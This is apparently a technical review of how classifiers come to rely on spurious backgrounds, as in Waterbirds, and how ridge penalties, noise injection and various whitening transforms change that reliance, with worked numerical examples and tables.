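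Speed also depends on how reliably the background goes with the label. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for wide networks in which the spurious feature dominates early training:

β_b(2α − 1) > β_x.

Here β_b and β_x are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. In Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background is only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If α were 0.6, the background would have to be five times as strong. When the condition holds, the network goes through an early period when it does better than chance on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and worse than chance on the rest.

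Fazla and Hashemi do not strictly define "strength", so their theorem does not establish that variance determines which features a model favours. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, using the whole image, only the bird or only the background. The response to the background settled much sooner than the response to the bird.

### The cheapest way to separate two classes

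Classifiers usually minimize a logistic loss instead of a squared error, and with this loss the preference need not fade. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. When a linear model is trained by gradient descent, the proportions of its weights approach those of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

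Holstege and colleagues rewrite this problem in whitened coordinates to expose its preference. Let wₖ be the weight along the k-th eigenvector and sₖ the eigenvalue. Whitening divides the data along that direction by √sₖ, so a classifier with the same outputs needs the weight vₖ = √sₖ wₖ. The sum of squared weights that the classifier minimizes then becomes

Σₖ wₖ² = Σₖ vₖ²/sₖ.

In whitened coordinates every direction has the same variance, so vₖ measures how strongly the output depends on direction k. Dividing by sₖ makes dependence on high-variance directions count less. In the two-pixel data, a given amount of dependence counts four times as much on the short axis as on the long axis. Holstege and colleagues show that adding a ridge penalty of any fixed strength to the logistic loss has the same effect.

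Suppose the core value is +1 for boats and −1 for trucks, while the background value is +3 for boats and −3 for trucks. Of all the weights that score boats at 1 and trucks at −1, those with the smallest sum of squares are 0.1 for the core and 0.3 for the background, so nine tenths of the score comes from the background.

A regularised model can still rely on the background when one image shows a boat on land, with a core value of +1 and a background value of −3. The background-reliant weights give this boat a score of −0.8. If the model had only these two inputs, it would have to drop the background and put a weight of 1 on the core, for a penalty of 1. But images have thousands of dimensions, and this boat may have some peculiarity that no other image shares, such as an odd reflection. If the peculiarity has a value of 5, a weight of 0.36 on it raises the boat's score to 1. Using the background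 for most images and memorizing the exception then gives a total penalty of only 0.23. With seven such exceptions, each with its own peculiarity, the penalty would be slightly higher than for relying on the core alone.

Similarly, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but had poor accuracy on new ones. A deep network is not a linear classifier, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that it operated in this network.

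Whitening makes every sₖ equal to 1, so the penalty no longer favours high-variance features. Holstege and colleagues whiten features before fitting a probe for this reason. However, whitening does not make the penalty favour the core feature. If we rescale the background in the example to +1 and −1 and leave out the exceptions, the weights with the smallest penalty are 0.5 and 0.5, so half of the score still comes from the background.

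### Shortcuts in a network's tangent kernel

A network with several layers transforms the pixels before the output, so the pixel covariance is no longer the right object to study. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel instead. For any two images, this kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other.

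The kernel has eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, and the eigenfunctions are the counterparts of a covariance matrix's eigenvectors. Each eigenfunction assigns a number to every image, and Lim and colleagues treat it as a feature that the network can learn. In very wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the error along each eigenfunction shrinks exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For a linear network, the kernel is the inner product of two inputs, so on centred data the eigenfunctions correspond to the principal directions of variance.

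Lim and colleagues analyze linear networks on data that fall into clusters, such as landbirds on land or waterbirds on land. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is

σ² + πm²,

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters, π is the cluster's share of the data and m is the distance of its centre from the origin. Clusters that follow the spurious pattern contain most of the data, so they have the larger eigenvalues and the network learns them faster.

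The next result concerns the trained network. With squared-error loss, the final weight on a cluster's direction has magnitude πm/(σ² + πm²). Take m = 1, two clusters that follow the pattern with 47.5% of the data each, and two clusters of exceptions with 2.5% each. If the within-cluster variance σ² is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, a ratio of about ten. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71. The imbalance between common and rare clusters therefore matters much more when images within a cluster differ a lot, as photographs do.

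This holds with unlimited data, no penalty and unlimited training time. That seems to conflict with the zero expected C of unpenalized regression, but the two results rest on different assumptions about the labels. Bombari and Mondelli assume that the label is a linear function of the core plus independent noise, so the background adds no information about the label once the core is known. In the cluster model the labels are +1 and −1, and no linear function of scattered points matches them exactly, so the best linear fit favours the clusters with the most data.

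#### Controlling the margin

Spectral decoupling is meant to stop a classifier from seeking a wide margin by penalizing large outputs instead of large weights. Lim and colleagues prove that, for a linear network, a very strong penalty of this kind leads to the same proportions between the weights as squared-error loss does. When the penalty is added to squared-error loss, it divides every weight by the same number, so the boundary between the classes does not move. The preference for the larger clusters remains in both cases, which is evidence that the search for a wide margin is not the only cause of shortcuts. The result does not show how much spectral decoupling helps at moderate strengths.

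#### Evidence from trained networks

Lim and colleagues look for the same pattern in a deep network by adapting a distinction from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the training labels, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Lim and colleagues measure availability by how closely a labelling of the images aligns with the top eigenvectors of the network's kernel.

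A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, was trained further on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. On both datasets, a "shortcut label" had a higher average availability than the true label, but the differences were small. On Waterbirds with the usual classification loss, the difference averaged 0.015 over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.045. With squared-error loss, it was 0.018, with a smaller spread of 0.008.

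The choice of shortcut label weakens this evidence further. Lim and colleagues constructed the label by looking at the trained network's predictions for each group of test images, so it was bound to match, to some extent, what the network had learned. Even so, the predictions on Waterbirds agreed with the shortcut label in only about 83% of cases, compared with 82% for the true label.

A more controlled test used digits with a small corner patch that correlated with the label. The patch's availability rose as the experimenters enlarged it from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square. They controlled the size of the spurious feature directly, much as Bombari and Mondelli set the eigenvalue in their Gaussian data.

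Availability can also fail to predict a shortcut. When Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, the network first classified almost every image as a landbird, because most training images show landbirds. The background had lower availability than the true label, but the network's test predictions ended up closer to the background than to the true label. The background's 95% agreement with the training labels probably outweighed the network's slower start in learning it.

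Pretraining can reverse the preference. Lim and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied mainly on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied mainly on the animal. For the pretrained network, the true label had higher availability than colour. The photographs and their pixel variances were the same for both networks, so nobody could have predicted from the spectrum of the raw images which feature each would favour.

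## Adding noise, rescaling and joint whitening compared

For a penalized linear regression, unlike a deep network, the covariance matrix of the raw inputs and their covariance with the label determine the typical weights. We can therefore calculate exactly how each kind of whitening changes the model's reliance on the background. We use the earlier example with one core value x and one background value b, but give b a variance of 4. As before, x has variance 1, the correlation between x and b is 0.8, and the label g equals x. The effective penalty τ is 0.5 throughout.

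Let ρ be the correlation and s the standard deviation of the background, here 2. The covariance of b with x is ρs = 1.6, and because g equals x, this is also its covariance with the label. The penalized weights w_x and w_b solve two equations, one for each input:

(1 + τ)w_x + ρs·w_b = 1

ρs·w_x + (s² + τ)w_b = ρs

To eliminate w_x, we multiply the upper equation by ρs and the lower one by 1 + τ, then subtract. This gives w_b = τρs / [(1 + τ)(s² + τ) − ρ²s²]. For a linear model with one background value, C is w_b times the covariance of b with the label, so

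C = τρ²s² / [(1 + τ)(s² + τ) − ρ²s²].

This is the one-dimensional case of Bombari and Mondelli's general formula. The numerator is 0.5 × 2.56 = 1.28 and the denominator is 1.5 × 4.5 − 2.56 = 4.19, so C is 0.31.

### Four treatments of the same background

The table compares the untreated data with three treatments. Noise whitening adds independent noise of variance 4 to b in both the training and test data. Rescaling divides b by 2, which gives it a variance of 1. Joint whitening calculates a linear whitening transform from the training data and applies it to x and b together in both the training and test data. The weights are for the original x and b, except that noise whitening uses the noisy b.

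| Treatment | Weight on x | Weight on b | C | In-distribution loss | Out-of-distribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.106 | 0.434 |
| Noise of variance 4 on b | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.223 |
| Rescaling b to variance 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.094 | 0.279 |
| Joint whitening | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The in-distribution losses are all similar, but the out-of-distribution loss is almost four times as high without treatment as with joint whitening. In this example, the difference between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution losses is always 2(1 − w_x)C. The penalty keeps the weight on x below 1, and the background makes up part of the shortfall as long as it is correlated with x. When the background is paired with x at random, this contribution adds error instead.

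Noise whitening is the only treatment that discards information. It has the highest in-distribution loss because the test backgrounds are noisy too. If we fit the model on noisy backgrounds and test it on clean ones, C is still 0.13, but the in-distribution loss falls to 0.094, lower than with no treatment, and the out-of-distribution loss is 0.199. Some of the higher in-distribution loss that Bombari and Mondelli measured on CIFAR-10 could likewise come from the noise in their test pictures.

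The table compares the treatments at a single penalty strength and does not show how each would do with its best penalty. With unlimited data and a label that equals x exactly, the best penalty is zero, and all four models then find the correct weights.

### Why joint whitening removes the reliance here

One way to whiten x and b together is to leave x unchanged, since its variance is already 1, and replace b with the part that x doesn't linearly predict. The best linear prediction of b from x is 1.6x, and the remainder, b − 1.6x, has variance 1.44. Dividing it by 1.2 gives a new coordinate with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with x. The label equals x and has no covariance with the new coordinate, so ridge regression gives the leftover part of the background a weight of zero and shrinks the weight on x from 1 to 1/(1 + τ), or 0.67.

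The same thing happens with any number of inputs. In whitened data every direction has an eigenvalue of 1, so the penalty multiplies every weight by 1/(1 + τ). The result is the unpenalized solution, shrunk evenly. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* gives a more general formula that leads to the same conclusion. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011) considers a ridge penalty of the form λwᵀΓw, where the matrix Γ sets how much each direction costs, and derives the systematic error in the weights as

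−λ(Σ + λΓ)⁻¹Γθ*.

With an ordinary ridge penalty, Γ = I and the error depends on the eigenvalues of Σ. Joint whitening is equivalent to setting Γ = Σ, which makes the error −λθ*/(1 + λ), the same proportion of every weight.

Since wᵀΣw is the variance of the model's output, joint whitening in effect penalizes that variance instead of the size of the weights. The penalty is then the same for large and small inputs that change the output equally. Holstege and colleagues find a similar equivalence for max-margin classifiers. On whitened data, such a classifier keeps every margin (the score on the correct side) at least 1 while minimizing the average squared margin, which discourages margins larger than necessary.

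### Block whitening leaves the correlation

When the background b is a single number, dividing it by its standard deviation is block whitening. The background then has variance 1, but its correlation with x is still 0.8. The covariance matrix of the two inputs therefore has an eigenvalue of 1.8 for the direction in which x and b rise together and 0.2 for the direction in which they differ. The penalty shrinks the second direction much more than the first. As a result, the model puts some weight on b, which leaves C at 0.20.

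Block whitening can even increase C. It gives every background direction a variance of 1, so it enlarges directions that had a smaller variance. If b had started with a variance of 0.1 and the same correlation of 0.8, whitening it would have raised C from 0.04 to 0.20. If the background also had a second value, with variance 4 and unrelated to the vehicle or the label, block whitening would lower the top-eigenvalue share from 98% to 50%. C would still rise fivefold, because the informative part of the background was in the small direction. A flatter background spectrum therefore does not guarantee less reliance. It helps when the misleading pattern is in the large directions, as it probably is with stretches of blue water.

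Unlike joint whitening, block whitening also requires someone to specify which inputs belong to the background. Joint whitening needs the covariance between core and background, which block whitening does not use.

### When joint whitening leaves some reliance

C is zero after joint whitening only because the unpenalized model ignores the background. In general, joint whitening at a given τ divides the unpenalized model's C by 1 + τ.

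Suppose the photographs are slightly blurred, so that the model receives x plus independent noise of variance 0.25, while the label still equals the true x. The background now gives the model extra information about the true x. Without a penalty, C is 0.26. With τ = 0.5, it is 0.36 on untreated data and 0.17 after joint whitening. Whitening removes the reliance caused by unequal eigenvalues, but not the reliance caused by the blur.

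Holstege and colleagues prove a related result for max-margin classifiers. In their artificial data, the label is +1 or −1, and the core value is the label plus noise with standard deviation σ. The background value is an attribute that usually matches the label, plus noise of the same size, with the sum multiplied by a scale factor. The data also has more uninformative inputs than training examples. As the dataset grows, the whitened classifier's weights on the core and background approach fixed values equal to the unpenalized least-squares weights.

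If the attribute matches the label in 90% of examples and σ is 0.1, the limits are 0.97 for the core and 0.02 for the background, measured before the scale factor. If σ is 1, they are 0.40 and 0.24. The scale factor doesn't affect the background's contribution to the output. So whitening removes the advantage of a large background, but a classifier still uses the background as extra evidence when the core is noisy.

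### Noise as an extra penalty

Noise whitening lowers C in a different way. Adding independent noise of variance v to b raises its variance from s² to s² + v but leaves its covariance with x and g unchanged, so

C = τρ²s² / [(1 + τ)(s² + v + τ) − ρ²s²].

The numerator is unchanged and the denominator is larger. The noise variance v appears only as an added penalty on b. In the example, the penalty on x is 0.5 and the penalty on b is now 4.5.

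Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) explain why in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*. They consider training on many noisy copies of the same data and average the loss over the noise. In linear regression, adding independent noise of equal variance to every input is then exactly equivalent to adding a ridge penalty, because the variance the noise adds to the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If only the background inputs receive noise, this penalty applies only to their weights.

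The equivalence is less simple for other models. In logistic regression, Wager and colleagues show that the penalty from noise is approximately the ridge penalty multiplied by the sum of p(1 − p) over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability of a class. An example with p = 0.5 contributes 0.25 to this sum, while one with p = 0.99 contributes about 0.01. A confident classifier can therefore keep large weights on a noisy background with little penalty.

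*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) analyses random-features models, one of the two model types in the CIFAR-10 noise test. When the inputs and noise are Gaussian and the model and dataset are large, the noise acts as a weighted ridge penalty. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) gives a version of this result for neural networks, in which the penalty matches the noise's effect on average and depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

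### Flattening and weakening

The example has only one background value, so the top eigenvalue's share is 100% before and after adding noise, and there is no spectrum to flatten. C still falls from 0.31 to 0.13, so the noise must have worked by weakening the signal.

Adding noise to b lowers its correlation with x from 0.8 to 0.57 and doubles its variance. The lower correlation accounts for the whole reduction in C. If only the correlation had changed, leaving the variance at 4, C would have fallen to 0.12. The larger variance raises it slightly, to 0.13.

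We now add another background value with variance 0.1 that is unrelated to everything else. It receives no weight, so C is unchanged under each treatment, but the background now has a spectrum.

| Treatment | Top-eigenvalue share of the background | C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.31 |
| Noise of variance 4 on each background value | 66% | 0.13 |
| Block whitening | 50% | 0.20 |

Block whitening flattens the spectrum more than the noise does but reduces C less, so the flatness of a background's spectrum is not enough to predict C.

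The same problem affects the earlier bound based on the shape of the background. The noise adds v both to b_max, the background's largest eigenvalue, and to S_min, the smallest variance left in any background direction after prediction from the core. However, b_max appears in the bound only because it limits how strongly the background can covary with the core. The noise does not change that covariance, so the original b_max is still a valid limit. We can therefore leave the numerator as it was and add v to the denominator:

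C ≤ b_max √τ σ_g / (2(S_min + v + τ)).

In the example with one background value, this lowers the bound from 0.73 to 0.24. The bound improves because b becomes harder to predict from x, which also makes b less useful for predicting x. The bound therefore does not support attributing the fall in C on CIFAR-10 to the flatter spectrum alone.

#### Clamping, rescaling and a changing penalty

The argument assumes that the noise leaves the covariance between background and core unchanged. The CIFAR-10 experiment broke this assumption by clamping the noisy pixels, which in the earlier calculation reduced the average difference between a bright and a dark pixel from 0.8 to 0.5. The numerator of C depends on the square of the covariance, so shrinking every background value by this proportion would cut the numerator by about 60%. Clamping also limits the added variance, which raises C by making the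 denominator smaller. The formula therefore can't give the exact size of the fall on CIFAR-10, though clamping is another way of weakening the signal.

Rescaling the background after adding noise would also change the numerator. Image pipelines often standardise pixel values. If we divide the noisy b by its new standard deviation, C falls further, from 0.13 to 0.08. Repeating the experiment with this step would therefore test noise and rescaling together.

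Finally, experimenters fix λ, not τ. Noise increases the eigenvalues of the data, and when data are limited this raises τ even if λ is unchanged. The CIFAR-10 ridge regression used 10,000 images with 3,072 inputs, so with λ = 1 the equation for τ limits it to between 1 and 1.44. In the scalar example, increasing τ by 44%, from 0.5 to 0.72, would raise C after noise from 0.13 to 0.15. No value of τ would raise it above 0.19, so a change in τ could not undo the reduction.

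### Variants of linear whitening

The different linear whitening transforms of a dataset produce the same predictions in ridge regression, because they differ only by a rotation, which does not change the sum of the squared weights. Besides ZCA whitening, Kessy and colleagues describe four common choices:

- ZCA-cor whitening standardises the data first, then keeps each new coordinate as strongly correlated as possible with its original.
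- PCA whitening packs as much as possible of the original variation into the first few coordinates.
- PCA-cor whitening does the same after standardising.
- Cholesky whitening works through the inputs in order and removes from each one what the earlier inputs predict, as in the calculation with b − 1.6x.

The variants give identical predictions but different weights on the new coordinates. The table shows these weights for the scalar example, where every variant gives a model with output 0.67x and a C of zero.

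| Variant | Weight on the core's new coordinate | Weight on the background's new coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesky, core first | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cholesky, background first | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| ZCA | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| ZCA-cor | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With ZCA, the model has a substantial weight on the background's new coordinate even though its output does not depend on the original background. Each new coordinate is a mixture of x and b, and the two contributions of b cancel. The weights on whitened inputs are therefore a poor guide to how much the model relies on the original inputs.

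Partial whitening does change the predictions. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) applies a variant called Soft-ZCA to the numerical representations in a code-search system. Soft-ZCA adds a small number ε to every eigenvalue before taking the square roots, so it enlarges directions with very little variance less than full whitening does. In the scalar example, ε = 0.1 gives a C of 0.04 and ε = 1 gives 0.18, compared with zero for full whitening. The direction that separates core from background has an eigenvalue of only 0.31, so even a moderate ε restores much of the penalty's bias against it.

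### Whitening and the correctness of explanations

The choice of variant matters more when someone wants to know which pixels a model uses. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested whether linear whitening makes feature attribution methods more accurate. These methods score each pixel of an image by its importance to the model's output.

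The difficulty comes from suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label by themselves but help a model remove noise from an input that is related to it. For example, part of the background may indicate the lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object. Attribution methods often give such background pixels high scores.

The images come from XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) designed so that the informative pixels are known. The whitening study's version has 10,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels, each containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks of four pixels on a background of random noise. The noise is either independent at every pixel or smoothed so that neighbouring pixels vary together. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel beside a shape then carries information about the noise underneath the shape.

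In the simplest of the four tasks, the model tells a T from an L when each has a fixed position. In a second, the shapes multiply the background instead of being added to it, and in a third, they move and rotate. The last task shows both shapes in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.

#### Transforms, models and scores

Clark and colleagues whitened the smoothed images in five ways. Three use the eigenvectors of a matrix and then rotate back to the pixels: sphering (also called ZCA), symmetric orthogonalization, and "optimal signal preserving" whitening, which is based on the correlation matrix. Symmetric orthogonalization is the same as ZCA in theory when the data are centred, but their implementation also used the pixels' standard deviations. The other two were Cholesky whitening, applied row by row from the top left pixel, and partial regression.

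Partial regression replaces each pixel with the part that the other pixels don't predict. It isn't strictly whitening, because the results can still be correlated. With two inputs, it only reverses the sign of their correlation.

Clark and colleagues trained logistic regression, a four-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. They used no ridge penalty, kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and required a test accuracy of at least 80%. They then applied 16 attribution methods and scored the explanations in two ways. Precision is the fraction of the k top-scoring pixels that are informative, where k is the number of informative pixels in the image. The other score, based on earth mover's distance, reflects how far the importance would have to move across the image to match the informative pixels, and equals 1 for a perfect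 match.

#### Results

Explanations were less precise on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preserving whitening brought both scores close to those for independent noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less. The Cholesky result may depend on the order of the pixels, and the experimenters tried only one order.

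These are averages over tasks, models and attribution methods, and the benefit varied widely among them. Symmetric orthogonalization improved the distance-based score only slightly when Clark and colleagues compared all 16 methods with and without it. Whitening also removes only linear relationships between pixels, but three of the four tasks are nonlinear.

They also analysed a case with two inputs. The core is x = g + e, where e is noise, and the background b is pure noise with a correlation of 0.8 with e. If both kinds of noise have variance 1, the best linear classifier uses x − 0.8b, because this removes part of the noise in x. After four of the five transforms, the best classifier still had a nonzero weight on the background's new coordinate. Only partial regression reduced this weight to zero.

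But the classifier still uses the background. Partial regression turns the core's coordinate into a multiple of x − 0.8b, which includes the background. The best classifier makes the same predictions after any reversible transform, so it depends on the original inputs in the same way. The transform only changes how that dependence is divided among the new coordinates.

#### Why these scores are not a measure of C

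In the XAI-TRIS tasks with added shapes, the background noise is independent of the label, so C is zero for every model, however much the model uses the background. The two-input classifier also has a C of zero, even though its weight on b is −0.8.

This kind of reliance can still cause errors when backgrounds change. In that example, the classifier's remaining noise has variance 0.36 on ordinary pairs. If we pair x with an unrelated b, the subtraction no longer cancels anything and the variance rises to 1.64, an increase that C does not measure. For a classifier that uses x alone, the variance is 1.

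The explanation scores are limited in a different way, because they measure agreement with the pixels that carry information about the label, which may not be the pixels the model relies on. A suppressor counts as unimportant by definition, so an attribution method loses points for highlighting a background pixel even if the model uses it. Whitening can also improve the scores without changing the model's dependence on the original image, because each whitened pixel is a mixture of original pixels.

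Attribution scores can mislead for other reasons. Clark, Wilming and Haufe found that popular methods were often no better than random scores or simple edge detectors at locating the informative pixels in the original benchmark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, conclude that explanations depend on how salient a feature is, not on how informative it is about the task. A cleaner explanation after whitening therefore doesn't show that a model relies less on a spurious background. To test that, researchers would need images whose backgrounds correlate with the label, and would have to measure C, or the out-of-distribution loss, before and after whitening.

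## What whitening can cost

Of the four treatments in the earlier comparison, joint whitening and added noise had the lowest out-of-distribution losses but the highest in-distribution losses. A researcher who saw only in-distribution results would choose to rescale the background and get an out-of-distribution loss of 0.279 instead of 0.111. As on CIFAR-10, a model that relies less on the background usually does worse on in-distribution data.

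### The penalty that ordinary data select

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the choice of a ridge penalty involves a similar trade-off. They keep the assumptions behind their formula for C: Gaussian inputs, and a label that is a weighted sum of the core values plus noise. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input values (core and background together), σ² the variance of the label noise, and s_min and s_max the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the whole covariance matrix. Their proposition has three parts, and each adds a condition:

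1. If d < n, the in-distribution loss falls as the penalty λ rises from zero. Beyond some value λ_L, it only rises.
2. If the core is also white already (Σ_xx = I), C is never negative, and it rises with λ at least up to some value λ_C.
3. If, in addition, d/n ≤ (s_min/4) × min(1, (2s_max/σ²)/(s_max/s_min + 1)²), then λ_C is at least as large as λ_L.

Under all three conditions, the penalty that minimizes in-distribution loss is above zero and at most λ_C. In that range, C is positive and still rising.

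The loss falls at first because a weak penalty reduces the error from label noise roughly in proportion to its strength, while adding systematic error in proportion only to the square of its strength. But C also grows in proportion to the strength of a weak penalty, so the first improvement in the loss comes with some reliance on the background.

For a numerical example, take 200 independent pairs of inputs. Each pair has a core value and a background value, both with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The label depends equally on all 200 core values and contains as much noise as signal. With 2,000 training examples, the formulas for large datasets give these results:

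| Penalty λ | C | In-distribution loss | Out-of-distribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| 1.9 | 0.15 | 1.36 | 1.57 |

Practitioners usually choose a penalty by fitting the model at several strengths and keeping the one with the lowest loss on validation data from the same source as the training data. Here they would choose 0.2, which gives a C of 0.17. Using no penalty would give a C of zero but a higher validation loss.

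The third condition is much stricter than necessary. In this example it would require more than 220,000 training examples, but with only 2,000 the best penalty is already well below the peak of C. Photographs are also unlikely to meet the condition. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, d/n is about 0.06, so the smallest eigenvalue would have to be at least a quarter of the average one, but many eigenvalues are tiny because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Still, Bombari and Mondelli observed the predicted pattern in their experiments. Around λ = 0.1 the loss was falling while C was rising, and C peaked at a penalty of about 1 on Gaussian data and about 10 on Color-MNIST.

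The last column of the table complicates the trade-off, because the out-of-distribution loss is also lowest at λ = 0.2. The match is exact because the example is symmetric, with the label spread evenly over the large and small directions. But the reason some penalty helps is more general. Without one, noise in the weights raises the loss on new pairings more than a moderate reliance on the background does. A positive C therefore doesn't always mean that the penalty is wrong.

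### Choosing between models

In these examples, in-distribution validation is more misleading for choosing between methods, such as the four treatments. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) finds the same problem with a ResNet-34 trained on Waterbirds, and argues that selecting by average validation accuracy tends to reject the models that generalize better. When the validation images have the same bias as the training images, a model that does not fully exploit the background scores lower.

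One remedy is to choose by a different measure. *Change is Hard* (2023) compares many measures on 12 datasets and finds that some tend to get worse as worst-group accuracy improves. The most reliable was worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the model's worst class, which requires labels but no information about backgrounds. Choosing by it lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of only 2.4% compared with an ideal choice.

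Group labels for the validation images also help, but only if there are enough images from the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a validation set with only two such images. A long search over settings can easily find a model that classifies both correctly by luck. Whitening doesn't require group labels, but checking whether it helped will probably require some.

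### Noise in the small directions

Joint whitening did best in the earlier comparison, where data were unlimited and the label had no noise. With 400 inputs and 2,000 noisy training examples, it does worse than ordinary ridge regression. If we whiten with the covariance of the training data and choose the penalty by in-distribution loss, the expected C is zero, but the in-distribution loss is 1.20 and the out-of-distribution loss is 1.48. Ordinary ridge regression with its best penalty has losses of 1.16 and 1.33. If we instead choose the penalty by out-of-distribution loss, the whitened model's loss there falls only to 1.41. When the penalty is far too strong, at λ = 1.9, whitening lowers the out-of-distribution loss from 1.57 to 1.51.

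The cause is accidental correlation in low-variance directions, which is the usual reason for adding a penalty. Half of the 400 directions have a variance of only 0.2, and after whitening the penalty no longer shrinks their noisy weights more than it shrinks the other weights.

Wadia and colleagues gave a much more general version of this warning in 2021, five years before the work on whitened probes. They proved that, for a broad class of networks, whitening removes information the network could have used to generalize, and in an extreme case removes all such information.

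### What a fully connected network can learn from

The theorem covers networks whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit computes a weighted sum of all the input values. The initial weights must be random and isotropic, so that rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. The later layers can have any form. Wadia and colleagues show that such a network learns from the training images only through their labels and inner products. The inner product of two images is the sum of the products of their matching pixel values, and it measures how similar the images are.

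Write the images as the columns of a table X and the first layer's weights as W, so that the first layer's outputs are Z = WX. The argument has four steps:

1. Rotating all the images together does not change the distribution of the initial outputs, because the initial weights favour no direction. Inner products are the only properties of a set of images that survive every rotation, so the distribution depends on nothing else.
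2. A step of gradient descent changes W by −η(∂L/∂Z)Xᵀ, where L is the loss and η the step size.
3. The outputs for the training images therefore change by −η(∂L/∂Z)XᵀX. The table K = XᵀX contains the inner products of all pairs of training images.
4. The later layers receive only Z, so they learn nothing about the images that K and the labels do not determine.

The network's output on a new image likewise depends on that image's inner products with the training images. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same order therefore doesn't affect how well such a network learns, because it leaves the inner products unchanged. A convolutional network would do worse on the scrambled images because its filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels.

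When there are no more images than input values (n ≤ d), whitening turns K into the identity matrix, so every image has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other image. Measured by inner product, two images of boats on blue water are then no more similar than an image of a boat and an image of a truck.

How much damage this does depends on which images are used to compute the whitening transform. Suppose the training set has a boat (2, 1, 0) and a truck (0, 1, 2), and the test image is another boat, (2, 0, 1). The table leaves out centring, as the theorem does.

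| Images used to calculate the transform | Test boat and training boat | Test boat and training truck |
|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 4 | 2 |
| The two training images | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| All three images | 0 | 0 |

If the whitening transform is computed from data that includes the test image, the whitened test image is orthogonal to every training image. Training then doesn't change the first layer's outputs for that image, so the network's prediction is no better than a guess. This can happen by accident when someone whitens a small dataset before splitting it into training and test sets.

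If the transform uses only the training images, the network still generalizes somewhat. The test boat's first-layer outputs move by 0.75 times the training boat's movement plus 0.25 times the truck's. The network can interpolate between training images in this way, but its later layers have learned nothing from how similar those images are to one another.

With more images than input values, K keeps some of its information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to describe everything the network can use. Without whitening, nd − (d² − d)/2 numbers are enough when n is well above d, and with whitening, (n − d)d are enough. The difference, (d² + d)/2, is the number of separate entries in a covariance matrix. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, whitening 4,000 images reduces the count by 62%, while whitening 50,000 reduces it by only 3%. Wadia and colleagues therefore expected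 whitening to do little harm when n is far larger than d.

### Whitened images in practice

They tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, using datasets of many sizes. For each size, they trained the same model on the original images, on images whitened with a transform computed from the training set, and on images whitened with a transform computed from both the training and test sets.

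Three-layer fully connected networks behaved as the theorem predicts. When the transform was computed with the test images included, the networks performed at chance level until the dataset was large enough. For MNIST, the threshold was 276 images rather than 784 (the number of pixels), because the digits vary measurably in only 276 directions. When the transform was computed from the training images alone, the networks did better than chance but worse than those trained on the original images.

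The harm persisted at larger dataset sizes than the count of usable numbers would lead us to expect. On CIFAR-10, a 20% performance gap remained at the largest dataset size, with over ten times as many images as input values. The count is therefore a poor guide to how much whitening reduces accuracy, since the few numbers it removes may matter most.

Small training sets give unreliable estimates of the covariance matrix, which could also have caused some of the harm. Wadia and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers fitted on 512 features from an untrained convolutional network. They calculated the whitening transform from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, whatever the size of the training set. This helped slightly but did not close the gap with unwhitened data.

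Wadia and colleagues also trained a wide residual network, a deep convolutional network to which the theorem does not apply. Whitening made it less accurate too, even with more training images than input values. But its accuracy began to recover at smaller training sets, which they attribute to the knowledge about images built into its design.

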